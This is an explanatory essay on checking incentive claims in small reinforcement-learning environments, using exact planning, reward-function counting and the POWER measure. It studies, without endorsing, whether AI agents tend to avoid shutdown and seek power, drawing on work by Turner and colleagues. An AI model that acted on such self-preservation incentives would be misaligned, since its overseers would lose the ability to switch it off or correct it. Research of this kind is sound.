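# Exact planning and trained agents as tests of incentive claims in small environments

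## Incentive claims and two ways to check them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting. The program, called the agent, takes an action, its environment changes, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many steps, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. The designer writes a reward function instead of programming the goal directly, and relies on the agent to reach the goal in the course of collecting reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of a maze in which the agent loses a point at every time step, so the shortest way out earns the most reward.

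A reward function can favour behaviour its designer did not have in mind. If the maze agent could knock a hole in a wall, that would save points too. An incentive claim is a statement that some behaviour raises an agent's reward in a given environment, for one reward function or for most of them. One much-discussed claim is that agents with very different goals all have a reason to avoid being switched off, because an agent that is off can do nothing more towards its goal. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell have used similar reasoning to argue that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power. Critics, including Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, suspect that people who worry about this are projecting human traits onto machines.

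In a small enough environment, calculation can settle part of this dispute. A researcher can write down everything that could happen and compute the best behaviour exactly, or train an agent there and watch what it does. The two checks bear on different claims, and matching each check to its claims takes some formal setup.

### States, policies and discounting

The usual mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, defines the reward as a function of the state, the action and the next state, while other authors define it as a function of the state alone.

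A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It may be deterministic, or it may assign probabilities to several actions. *Making Sequences of Good Decisions Given a Model of the World* (Brunskill, 2026), a lecture for a Stanford course, uses the example of a Mars rover that can occupy seven positions in a row and move left or right. Two actions in each of seven states make $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies, which is a lot to compare by hand for such a small world.

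To compare them one needs a single score for a whole stream of rewards. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, supplies it by shrinking each reward according to how late it comes:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

Brunskill's rover earns 10 at the right-hand end, 1 at the left-hand end and nothing in between. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 1/2$, a rover that starts in the middle and moves right three times scores $\tfrac{1}{8} \times 10 = 1.25$, and one that moves left three times scores 0.125. When $\gamma$ is near 0, almost nothing but the next reward counts. When it is near 1, rewards in the distant future dominate the total. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 when $\gamma = 0.5$ and 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Changing $\gamma$ can therefore change which policy is best, even if the rewards stay the same.

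The value of a policy at a state is the score it earns on average from there. An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state. Each state has only one highest value, but several policies can achieve it. This matters for incentive claims because if every state adds the same amount to the score, every policy is optimal and "the optimal policy avoids shutdown" has no clear meaning. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) handles ties by counting an action as optimal whenever at least one optimal policy takes it.

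So far, we have assumed that the model is known. Computing an optimal policy from known transition and reward functions is called planning. A reinforcement learning agent normally starts without these functions. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) states the standard assumption that both are hidden from the agent, which has only samples, each consisting of a state, the action taken there, the next state and the reward received. The agent learns a policy from these samples by trial and error, and that policy may not be optimal.

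### A shutdown choice with five states

The running example is a small environment in which the agent starts by either accepting or avoiding shutdown. If it accepts, it enters an off state, O, which it can never leave. If it avoids shutdown, it enters state h and must move to A or B at the next step, both of which are also permanent.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | accept shutdown | O |
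| start | avoid shutdown | h |
| h | go to A | A |
| h | go to B | B |
| O | stay | O |
| A | stay | A |
| B | stay | B |

Every transition is deterministic. Each state has its own reward, $R(\text{start})$, $R(O)$, $R(h)$, $R(A)$ and $R(B)$, which the agent collects at each time step it spends there. Only two of the five states offer a choice, so there are four deterministic policies, but two of them accept shutdown and differ only in what they would do at h, which they never reach. That leaves three possible histories. The agent is off forever, or it spends one step in h and then stays in either A or B forever.

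The set-up treats O like any other state, so it could carry the highest reward of the five. The agent goes on collecting reward after someone switches it off. Turner and colleagues model shutdown in the same way, as a terminal state in which every action leads back to that state. Their example is similar but slightly larger, with two groups of states to choose between besides the off state.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, use a different convention. They study nearly the same choice but let the agent collect the shutdown state's reward only once, and they assume that no reward is negative. Under those rules, a modest reward that the agent can collect repeatedly may outweigh a large one for shutting down. Two analyses of "the shutdown problem" can therefore reach different answers because of a single difference in how they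 define the environment, so it is worth checking the definitions before comparing results.

### Three claims about the same behaviour

Somebody who says that this environment gives an agent an incentive to avoid shutdown could mean any of the following:

- Avoiding shutdown is optimal for this reward function.
- Avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.
- A trained agent will avoid shutdown.

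The claim about this reward function is the narrowest. It covers one choice of five rewards and a discount factor, so it is either true or false. If the reward is 1 in state O and 0 in every other state, the claim is false, however agents behave elsewhere.

The claim about most reward functions needs a definition of "most", because there are infinitely many ways to assign five numbers. Turner and colleagues define it by comparing all the ways of rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states. If the five rewards all differ, there are $5! = 120$ rearrangements, counting the original. An action is optimal for most reward functions, compared with a rival, if it is optimal under at least as many rearrangements as the rival is, whatever the starting reward function.

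*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) illustrates the shuffling of rewards with an eight-state environment. The shutdown state has a reward of 3, every other state has a reward of at most 2, and shutting down is optimal. Swapping the 3 with the 1 assigned to a state where the agent can stay indefinitely makes going to that state optimal, unless the agent discounts very steeply. An environment with many such states allows many such swaps, but it has only one shutdown state.

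This way of counting gives every rearrangement equal weight. Designers do not choose reward functions at random, and Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that some rearrangements may be likelier in practice than others. A result that holds for most reward functions in this sense is therefore not necessarily probable in practice. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision trees instead of MDPs. He represents complete ignorance of an agent's final goals by a randomly generated utility function, drawn so that no outcome gets special treatment and no assignment of utilities is ruled out in advance. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals.

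A claim about a trained agent, by contrast, is about what a particular learning algorithm produces after a particular amount of training on particular experience. The agent is optimal only if training gets that far. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) starts from the observation that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal for their reward. Krakovna and Kramar add that an agent may not learn to optimise the reward its designers trained it on, and that whatever goal it does learn is not a random pick from all possible goals, because training shaped it.

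A theorem about optimal policies, such as the one Turner and colleagues prove, covers the claim about most reward functions in environments that meet its conditions. It does not settle the claim for a single reward function, which may be an exception, or for trained agents. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to learned policies, but they caution that learned policies are rarely optimal in practice.

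It is easy to slide from one of these claims to another. Bostrom does so in his well-known statement of instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain means are useful for almost any end. He writes that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, "implying that" many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad calls the claim about usefulness Goal Realization and the claim about behaviour Goal Pursuit, and argues that the inference from the first to the second needs its own support. For example, money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it.

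The distinction is right, but the bank robbery does not map neatly onto an MDP, where the scruple against robbery would be part of the reward function, as a penalty for robbing. The example then shows that one particular reward function can differ from most, not that an agent might fail to do what its reward function favours. Thorstad's complaint that the model of Turner and colleagues leaves out training is closer to the gap between optimal policies and trained agents. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues separately for the claims that many goals give an incentive to seek power and that training would reinforce such goals.

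### Present, revealed and pursued

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides terms for distinguishing an incentive from an agent's behaviour. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would increase performance, whether measured by reward, accuracy or something else. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour.

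Their example is a system that recommends articles and is scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. If some users are easier to predict than others, driving away the difficult ones would raise the score, so the system has an incentive to do so. The incentive stays hidden from a learning algorithm that gets no information about how its recommendations change the audience. A larger procedure that trains several copies of the system and keeps the higher-scoring ones may reveal the incentive, because those scores reflect the changed audience. Even then, the system might not pursue it, because working out which articles drive people away could be too hard, or other ways to raise the score could be easier.

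The last possibility shows that "present" is weaker than "optimal", because a behaviour can raise performance compared with not doing it and still do worse than a third option. The two notions coincide at the start of the five-state example, where the agent can only accept or avoid. If the agent then picks the better of A and B, avoiding raises its return exactly when avoiding is the only optimal choice.

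Exact planning addresses whether an incentive is present. The researcher specifies the transitions, rewards and discount factor, then computes what an optimal agent would do. By repeating this for many reward functions, she can count how many lead to the behaviour and check a claim that most of them do. But the calculation involves no learning, so it cannot show whether a learning agent would find the behaviour.

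Training an agent can help test both whether an incentive is revealed and whether a learner pursues it. Pursuit can be checked directly by running the trained agent and seeing whether it goes to h. Checking whether the incentive is revealed takes more inference, because the definition refers to what would happen given enough capacity and experience, and any actual run has a limited amount of both. If an agent reliably learns to avoid shutdown when doing so increases reward, that is good evidence of a revealed incentive. Failure to learn this is harder to interpret. Krueger and colleagues list limited capacity, insufficient training and chance as possible explanations, and they built extremely simple test environments to rule these out.

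Training also cannot replace the calculation. A badly trained agent may avoid shutdown in an environment where accepting it yields more reward, and an observer who saw only the behaviour might infer an incentive that does not exist.

Both checks are easy to run in the five-state example. They might seem unnecessary there, since the three histories can be compared by hand and a theorem already describes what optimal policies tend to do in environments of this general shape. What does a researcher learn from each check that she did not already know?

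## Computing optimal policies by value iteration

Exact planning starts from a complete model of the environment. If the researcher also knew how much each state was worth to an agent that acts optimally, she could pick the best action in any state by looking at where each action leads. But a state's worth depends on the actions the agent will take afterwards. Value iteration gets around this circularity by starting with a guess at the values and correcting it repeatedly. *MDP Geometry, Normalization and Value Free Solvers* (Mustafin, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to Richard Bellman's work of 1957.

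### The Bellman update

The usual first guess is that every state is worth nothing, so $V_0(s) = 0$. The algorithm then goes through all the states and gives each one a new value:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_k(s')$$

The sum is the average value, according to the old table, of the next state if the agent takes action $a$. The update picks the action with the highest average, discounts that average by one step and adds the reward for the current state. This is called the Bellman update, and one pass through all the states is called a sweep.

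Here the five-state shutdown example has $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of 0 at start, 0.6 at O (off), 0.2 at h, 0.7 at A and 0.4 at B. The last column of the table gives the action at start that leads to the higher value.

| Sweeps | O | h | A | B | start | Better action at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.00 | accept |
| 2 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 0.76 | 0.54 | accept |
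| 6 | 2.81 | 2.78 | 3.28 | 1.87 | 2.21 | accept |
| 7 | 3.13 | 3.15 | 3.65 | 2.09 | 2.53 | avoid |
| 33 | 5.81 | 6.28 | 6.78 | 3.88 | 5.63 | avoid |
| limit | 6.00 | 6.50 | 7.00 | 4.00 | 5.85 | avoid |

The preferred action changes at the seventh sweep because each sweep lets the agent plan one step further ahead. When the first guess is zero, $V_k(s)$ is the best score the agent could get if everything stopped after $k$ steps, which is how Brunskill introduces the algorithm. With only six rewards left to collect, the agent loses more from the poor reward at h than it gains by reaching A. A researcher who stopped after six sweeps would therefore find an action that is best for a short-lived agent but wrong for the agent she meant to study.

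### Why the values settle down

Parr's lecture slides, *Markov Decision Processes* (2026), give the standard argument that the value iteration update is a contraction. If any two tables of values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, their averages over next states also differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and discounting shrinks that to $\gamma\varepsilon$. The rewards are the same in both calculations, and taking the maximum over actions cannot widen the difference. The updated tables therefore differ by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, as the definition of a contraction requires.

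Now let one of the two tables hold the true optimal values $V^*$. The update leaves that table unchanged, because optimal values already satisfy the equation. Every sweep therefore brings the other table closer to it by a factor of at least $\gamma$:

$$\max_s |V_k(s) - V^*(s)| \le \gamma^k \max_s |V_0(s) - V^*(s)|$$

In the example, the initial guess is wrong by 7 at A, and the error there after $k$ sweeps is exactly $7 \times 0.9^k$. The argument does not hold at $\gamma = 1$, because the agent can then collect 0.7 at A forever and the computed value of A grows by 0.7 per sweep without limit. Brunskill notes that the algorithm still converges without discounting if the agent is certain to reach a terminal state, which presumably means a state that gives no further reward, unlike O.

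Value iteration takes longer for a more patient agent, one with $\gamma$ closer to 1. For rewards between 0 and 1, RL Theory's *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound* shows that $\ln(1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)))/(1-\gamma)$ sweeps are always enough to bring the error below $\varepsilon$. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes at most 70 sweeps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 922 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

### When to stop, and what the answer guarantees

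The researcher can't measure the error directly, since she doesn't know $V^*$. She can measure how much the table changed in the last sweep. Call the largest change in any state $\delta$. The old table's distance from $V^*$ is at most $\delta$ plus the new table's distance, and the new table's distance is at most $\gamma$ times the old one's. Solving for the old table's error gives at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, a bound that Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, credit to Porteus (1971). The new table is closer by another factor of $\gamma$:

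$$\varepsilon = \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Many implementations stop when the change in values between iterations falls below a small fixed number, such as 0.01. Because the error bound has $1 - \gamma$ in its denominator, the error can still be large when $\gamma$ is close to 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a last change of 0.01 is compatible with an error of 0.99.

To get a policy from the table, the computer picks, in each state, the action with the highest reward plus discounted next value, which gives the greedy policy. Singh and Yee prove that if every value in the table is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value, the greedy policy's value falls short of the optimum by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Seoul National University's *Infinite Horizon Problems* (2020) gives a matching stopping rule. Once the last change is below a chosen tolerance times $(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$, the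 greedy policy is within that tolerance of optimal.

*Upper bounds on policy loss*, a set of lecture notes, says the loss bound is quite likely loose, as it is in the shutdown example. After six sweeps, the bound allows a loss of about 67, although no policy in this environment can score more than 7. The greedy policy at that point wrongly accepts shutdown, and its actual loss is 0.45.

A guarantee about a policy's score doesn't guarantee which action it takes, and for an incentive claim this is a bigger problem than looseness. A policy "within 0.5 of optimal" could accept shutdown in this example, because accepting lowers the score by only 0.45. Singh and Yee make a related point about tasks where the agent has to reach a goal. With a low enough discount factor, a policy that never reaches the goal may score almost as well as one that goes straight to it.

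What the researcher needs is a check on the action itself. For each action at a state, she computes the action value

$$Q(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

from her approximate table. If the table is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, each action value is within $\gamma\varepsilon$. In the worst case the best-looking action is overrated by that amount and the runner-up is underrated by the same amount. So if the gap between them is more than $2\gamma\varepsilon$, the best-looking action really is optimal.

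After seven sweeps of the example, the estimated value of avoiding shutdown is 0.02 higher than that of accepting it. This ordering is correct, but it isn't yet proven because the threshold is about 6. The lead first exceeds the threshold after 33 sweeps, when the lead is 0.42 and the threshold is 0.39. This proves that avoiding shutdown is optimal for this reward function, even though the value estimates are still off by as much as 0.22.

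Policy iteration, which Mustafin and colleagues trace to Howard (1960), does not need the error bound. It starts with some policy, computes its value exactly by solving one linear equation per state, switches to the greedy policy for those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Each round takes a lot of computation, but according to Parr it usually needs very few rounds. In the example, it would end with the exact action values in the start state, 5.85 for avoiding and 5.40 for accepting.

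### Ties and the discount factor

If two actions are exactly equally good, the gap between their computed values never exceeds the error bound, however long the computer runs. A program that then picks the first action on its list will report a preference that doesn't exist. It should report a tie, or at least an unresolved case.

How often ties occur depends on the rewards. If O, h, A and B each have a reward of either 0 or 1, there are 16 possible reward functions. For any $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1, avoiding is strictly better under 7 of them, accepting is strictly better under 5, and the two tie under the remaining 4. Avoiding is therefore optimal for 11 of the 16 if ties count and 7 if they don't, so the treatment of ties determines whether it is optimal for most of these reward functions. Continuous rewards remove most of this problem. Turner and colleagues prove that if rewards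 come from a continuous distribution, two policies that lead to different discounted state visits tie with probability zero. The two policies that accept shutdown still tie at start, but they don't differ in the action under study.

The running example also shows exactly where a change in $\gamma$ changes the answer. Multiplying the values of h and O by $1-\gamma$ turns the comparison at start into a simple condition. Avoiding is better when

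$$(1-\gamma)R(h) + \gamma \max(R(A), R(B)) > R(O)$$

With the rewards above, the left side is $0.2 + 0.5\gamma$ and the right side is 0.6. Avoiding is optimal when $\gamma$ is above 0.8, accepting is optimal below it, and at 0.8 they tie. Both sides are straight lines in $\gamma$, so in this environment the preferred action at start can switch at most once, whatever the rewards are. Other environments may have more switches, but Turner and colleagues show that the number is finite for any fixed reward function. Their general limit for an environment like this one is 44 different sets of optimal policies, far more than actually occur.

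So an incentive claim that doesn't mention a discount factor is incomplete. Parr observes that people often set $\gamma$ unrealistically low because the algorithms then converge faster, and that this makes the policies slightly short-sighted. In the shutdown example, lowering $\gamma$ can make the agent accept shutdown instead of avoiding it.

### Checking a claim about most reward functions

To test whether avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions, the researcher chooses a probability distribution over reward functions and draws, say, 10,000 of them. She runs value iteration on each one and checks which action is optimal at start. The fraction for which avoiding shutdown is optimal estimates what Turner and colleagues call the action's optimality probability.

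The running example is simple enough to work out the exact answer. Let the five rewards be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let $X$ stand for the left side of the condition above. $X$ lies between 0 and 1, and the chance that a uniform $R(O)$ falls below any such number is the number itself. The probability that avoiding is optimal is therefore the average of $X$. $R(h)$ averages 1/2 and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so

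$$P(\text{avoid is optimal}) = \frac{1-\gamma}{2} + \frac{2\gamma}{3} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{6}$$

This probability is 0.5 for an agent that optimizes only the next reward, 0.65 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and nearly 2/3 for $\gamma$ close to 1. The extra option explains the whole effect, because the probability would be 0.5 at every discount factor if h led only to A.

A frequency estimated from 10,000 samples would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35/10{,}000}$, or about 0.005, so most estimates would fall between 0.64 and 0.66. With 100 samples, the standard error would be about 0.05.

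The standard error covers only random variation from sampling. It doesn't reflect whether the distribution was a sensible choice, which can matter much more. For example, if the reward at O is uniform between 0 and 2 while the others stay between 0 and 1, the probability of avoiding is halved, to 0.325.

Turner and colleagues define "most" without choosing a distribution over reward functions. They count the rearrangements of one reward function at a time, and the result has to hold for every starting function. For the rewards 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 at $\gamma = 0.9$, avoiding is optimal under 80 of the 120 rearrangements and accepting under 40. This two-thirds share for avoiding is close to the sampled frequency.

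But with the rewards 1, 0.999, 0.95, 0.01 and 0, still at $\gamma = 0.9$, avoiding is optimal in 56 of the 120 rearrangements and accepting in 64. Avoiding is always better when O gets either of the two lowest rewards (48 rearrangements), and accepting is always better when O gets either of the two highest (another 48). When O gets 0.95, avoiding is better in only 8 of the remaining 24, because going through h to reach a reward of 1 or 0.999 is worthwhile only if the reward at h is also high. So in the running example at $\gamma = 0.9$, avoiding shutdown is optimal for 65% of uniformly drawn reward functions, yet the claim about "most" in the sense of Turner and colleagues is false.

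This doesn't contradict their theorems. Their result for every discount factor requires the futures open to the agent after one action to include a relabelled copy of the futures open after the other. Here accepting leads straight to a permanent state and avoiding takes a step longer, so no relabelling makes them match. Adding a one-step delay on the way to O would make a match possible. Their result for agents that maximise average reward does cover the example, because rewards along the way don't affect the long-run average. The count is consistent with that result. With a discount factor above 0.999, 80 rearrangements of the same five rewards make avoiding optimal and 40 make accepting optimal.

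The sampled frequency is an average of the counts over rearrangements when rewards are independent and identically distributed, because every rearrangement of a given set of rewards is then equally likely. If avoiding is optimal for at least as many rearrangements as accepting for every reward function, it must also be optimal at least as often in the sample. The reverse doesn't follow, since an average of 0.65 can include sets of rewards for which accepting is optimal more often. Looking for those sets requires rearranging individual reward functions, which soon becomes laborious, since even ten states allow more than 3.6 million rearrangements.

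### POWER

Counting optimal actions shows how often the agent would go to h. It doesn't show how useful it is to be there. For that, Turner and colleagues define a quantity they call POWER. It is the optimal value of a state, averaged over a distribution of reward functions, with two adjustments:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

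The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent cannot control the reward for the state it is already in. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

At O the agent collects $R(O)$ forever. Without the first reward, the discounted sum is $\gamma R(O)/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ gives $R(O)$. With uniform rewards, its average is 1/2. At h the agent moves to the better of A and B, so the same calculation gives the average of $\max(R(A), R(B))$, which is 2/3. Neither average depends on $\gamma$.

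A and B have a POWER of 1/2, the same as O. Being switched on does not in itself increase POWER, since an agent stuck in A forever has no more of it than one that is off. State h differs from these states because it gives the agent a choice.

Like the sampled frequency, POWER depends on the distribution over reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution gives a reward of 1 at O and 0 elsewhere, O has a POWER of 1 and h has a POWER of 0. An action that leads to a state with more POWER is not always optimal more often. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, because the state with more POWER is a detour for most reward functions. A study that reports only one of these numbers therefore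 does not establish the other. Studies of small deterministic environments have little reason to omit either, since Turner and colleagues have published code that computes both.

### Costs and limits

With $S$ states and $A$ actions, one sweep over a full table of transition probabilities takes on the order of $S^2A$ operations, which is negligible for five states. Sampling 10,000 reward functions multiplies the work, but some of it can be reused because the transitions stay the same. Turner and colleagues suggest using the discounted number of visits that each policy makes to each state, which doesn't depend on the rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy that goes to A makes 1 discounted visit to start, 0.9 to h and 8.1 to A. Multiplying these by the rewards of the first example and adding the results gives the policy's value, 5.85, with no further sweeps. This method works well for three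 histories but would work badly for millions.

Any planner that must handle arbitrary tables needs time that grows with the number of states, since even writing down a policy takes one entry per state. RL Theory illustrates this dependence with an environment in which a third of the states give a reward of 1 forever, a third give 0 forever, and each of the rest has a single action that leads to a state with reward 1. To find those actions, the planner has to search the table, which again takes on the order of $S^2A$ operations.

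The number of states also grows quickly as the model becomes more detailed. A grid of 25 squares with one agent and 10 on/off switches has 25,600 possible states. With 30 switches, it has about 27 billion. Some large problems have enough structure to allow a shortcut, but RL Theory warns that a compact description doesn't guarantee one. Planning is provably very hard in general for environments whose transitions can be split into separate factors, as might be possible with these switches.

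The model also has to be accurate. Singh and Yee extend their loss bound to rewards that are each off by up to $\alpha$, which adds $2\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ to the possible loss. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 in the rewards can lower the policy's value by 2 units. In an invented environment the researcher defines the rewards, so this matters mainly when the small model is meant to represent something else.

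Finally, value iteration assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. Suppose the off switch is sometimes broken and the agent can't see whether it is. The best action then depends on the probability the agent assigns to the switch working, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The planner needs a value for every such probability, so it can no longer go through the cases one by one. This makes exact solutions much harder to compute, even when the underlying environment is tiny. Turner and colleagues, whose theorems assume full observability, note that most real-world tasks are only partially observable and leave them to future work.

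## What an exact computation adds to a proof

Suppose a researcher lengthens the shutdown example by one step, so that an agent that accepts shutdown passes through a waiting state, w, before it reaches O. She draws 10,000 sets of uniform rewards, runs value iteration on each at $\gamma = 0.9$, and finds that avoiding shutdown is optimal for about two-thirds of them. A theorem by Turner and colleagues implies that, in this environment, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of such reward functions. So although her result looks like experimental support for an incentive claim, correct code could not have produced the opposite result except through sampling error.

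Where a theorem applies, exact planning therefore only rechecks the mathematics, provided that the code is correct and the environment meets the theorem's conditions. Value iteration is itself a deduction from the transitions and rewards, so the program takes a longer route to a result that was already certain. This holds only for what the theorem states, so how much more exact planning can add depends on the theorems.

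### What the theorems cover

Proposition 6.9 of Turner and colleagues compares two actions, $a$ and $a'$, at one state. Each action has a collection that records, for every policy choosing that action, the discounted number of visits to each state. The proposition requires that swapping some pairs of states turns the collection for $a'$ into part of the collection for $a$. In the lengthened example, swapping w with h and O with A turns the only history that follows acceptance into the history that ends in A. Avoiding also allows a history that ends in B, so its collection contains more than the swapped collection for acceptance.

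The proposition has two conclusions, which hold at every discount factor from 0 to 1:

- If the agent cannot return to its current state after $a'$, then $a$ leads to at least as much POWER as $a'$ for most reward distributions.
- If the agent can get from its current state to the states beyond $a$ and $a'$ only by taking one of those two actions (or an equivalent one) there, then $a$ is optimal for most reward functions, compared with $a'$.

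"Most" has the rearrangement meaning throughout. The reverse claims fail for $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1 when at least one of the extra histories is the unique best choice for some reward function and discount factor. The history ending in B meets this condition.

A step-by-step match is hard to achieve. Theorem 6.13 does not require one, but it applies only to agents that maximise average reward. For a given reward function, average reward depends only on the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. The theorem compares two sets, D and D′, of patterns of these shares that the agent can bring about. If swapping states turns D′ into part of D, and the patterns in D and D′ share no states with any other pattern that could be uniquely best, then for most reward functions D is at least as likely as D′ to contain an optimal pattern.

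Under Corollary 6.14, if an agent can reach two states where it can stay forever, average-optimal policies tend to end up somewhere other than the first. If it can also reach a third such state, the reverse claim is false. The original five-state example has three such states, O, A and B, so the corollary covers it even though Proposition 6.9 does not. The agent cannot leave O, so ending up elsewhere means never entering it. The corollary is weaker for states the agent can leave. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. The robot tends not to stay there, but it may well pass through.

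### The size of the effect

Proposition 6.9 shows that avoiding is favored, with a probability of at least one half of being optimal, but it doesn't give the exact probability. In the lengthened example with uniform rewards, exact computation gives 0.617 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 0.666 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

The actual share can be far above the floor. Suppose h leads to $k$ permanent states instead of two, the agent maximises average reward, and all the rewards differ. Then O is the best of the $k + 1$ permanent states in one out of every $k + 1$ rearrangements, so avoiding is optimal in a share $k/(k+1)$ of them. That share is two-thirds for two states and 99.9% for a thousand, but the corollary gives the same floor for both.

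Turner and colleagues ask whether the incentive is stronger in an environment where the theorem holds under a million swaps than in one where it holds under a single swap, but they leave the question open. In this very regular case, counting by hand shows that it is. Researchers need the share to tell whether an incentive is slight or overwhelming, and in a less regular environment they would probably have to compute it.

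### Wrong code and unmet conditions

A mismatch between the program's result and the theorem reveals an error. If the program calculates that accepting shutdown is optimal for 60% of reward functions in the lengthened example, the code, the proof or the researcher's reading of the theorem's conditions is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that there is no error, because some errors don't change the tested number.

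The conditions are easy to misjudge, especially when chance is involved. Suppose that in the five-state example, moves out of h go wrong one time in ten, so that an agent heading for A lands in B, or vice versa. No policy then ends in A with certainty. Swapping states therefore cannot turn "off forever" into anything the agent can achieve by avoiding shutdown, so neither Theorem 6.13 nor its corollary applies.

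The computation still works with the slips. For an agent that maximises average reward, avoiding is optimal for 63% of uniformly drawn reward functions, down from 67% without them. But the theorem's conclusion no longer holds, because with the rewards 1, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0, accepting is better in 64 of the 120 rearrangements. Whenever the 0 is assigned to A or B, a one-in-ten chance of ending up there lowers the average reward by more than the agent could gain by choosing among the high rewards.

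A forum commenter raised the same problem about Pac-Man, which Turner and colleagues use as an illustration. They treat "game over" as a terminal state and argue that average-optimal policies tend to avoid dying immediately, because a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. The commenter imagined a version in which one ghost always moves at random. Since the ghosts' positions are part of the state, no policy can guarantee a particular final configuration, and the proof no longer applies. Staying alive may still be optimal for most reward functions, but someone would have to check this by computation or find another proof. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes the required match hard to satisfy.

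Both the proof and the program also take the states as given. In the same forum discussions, the commenter considered an environment whose state records all the agent's actions. If every state, including "off", offers the same number of actions and the record distinguishes them all, the environment is a tree whose branches all have the same shape. With independent, identically distributed rewards, every state then has the same POWER, and accepting shutdown is optimal as often as avoiding it. One of the paper's authors replied that the agent's design determines what its states record, so the choice is not arbitrary. That is a reasonable answer for an actual system, but in an invented environment the researcher chooses what the states record, and more computing won't show whether she chose well.

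### When seeking POWER is a detour

In their Appendix B, Turner and colleagues reject the general claim that optimal policies seek power, using the environment in which the state with more POWER is a detour for most reward functions. That claim is therefore too broad a summary of the theorems.

A small change to the original shutdown example reproduces their numbers. If the agent can leave O by moving to h, "off" becomes a standby mode. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, an agent in O can get the best of three rewards, because it can stay there or go on to A or B. The best of three uniform rewards averages 3/4, which is the POWER of O in this limit, while the POWER of h is still 2/3. Accepting shutdown therefore seeks more POWER than avoiding it.

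Accepting is optimal only if O has the highest reward of the three, which happens a third of the time. If A or B has the highest reward, going through O delays the agent's arrival there by a step. A patient agent loses almost no value from this delay, so the POWER of O barely falls, but any loss makes accepting suboptimal. Turner and colleagues loosely describe this as the difference between mean and median optimal value.

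For any discount factor $\gamma$, the same calculation gives a POWER of $2/3 + \gamma^2/12$ for O and 2/3 for h, and a probability of $1/2 - \gamma/6$ that accepting is optimal. The two measures therefore disagree at every $\gamma$ above 0. Adding the exit from O to the original example raises the POWER of O from 1/2 to as much as 3/4, but doesn't change the best action at start for any reward function.

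The forum commenter had a still simpler case, aimed at the claim in the paper's abstract that most reward functions make it optimal to seek power in environments with certain symmetries. Five states stand in a row. In each of the first four the agent can stay or move on to the next, it can never go back, and the last state stands for shutdown. The commenter compared it to a car in a one-way street. With uniform rewards and $\gamma$ close to 1, the numbers are:

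| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (off) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Probability that moving on is optimal | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | none |

Every move forward gives up POWER, and yet in the first three states moving forward is optimal for most reward functions.

One author replied that the theorems are correct for this environment. An average-optimal agent that starts in state 1 tends to end up somewhere other than the last state, with probability 4/5 under uniform rewards, as Corollary 6.14 requires. The results on POWER and on optimality agree when two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. In the street, the sets overlap because everything the agent can reach by moving on remains available if it stays. The author agreed that the paper should have explained this condition better.

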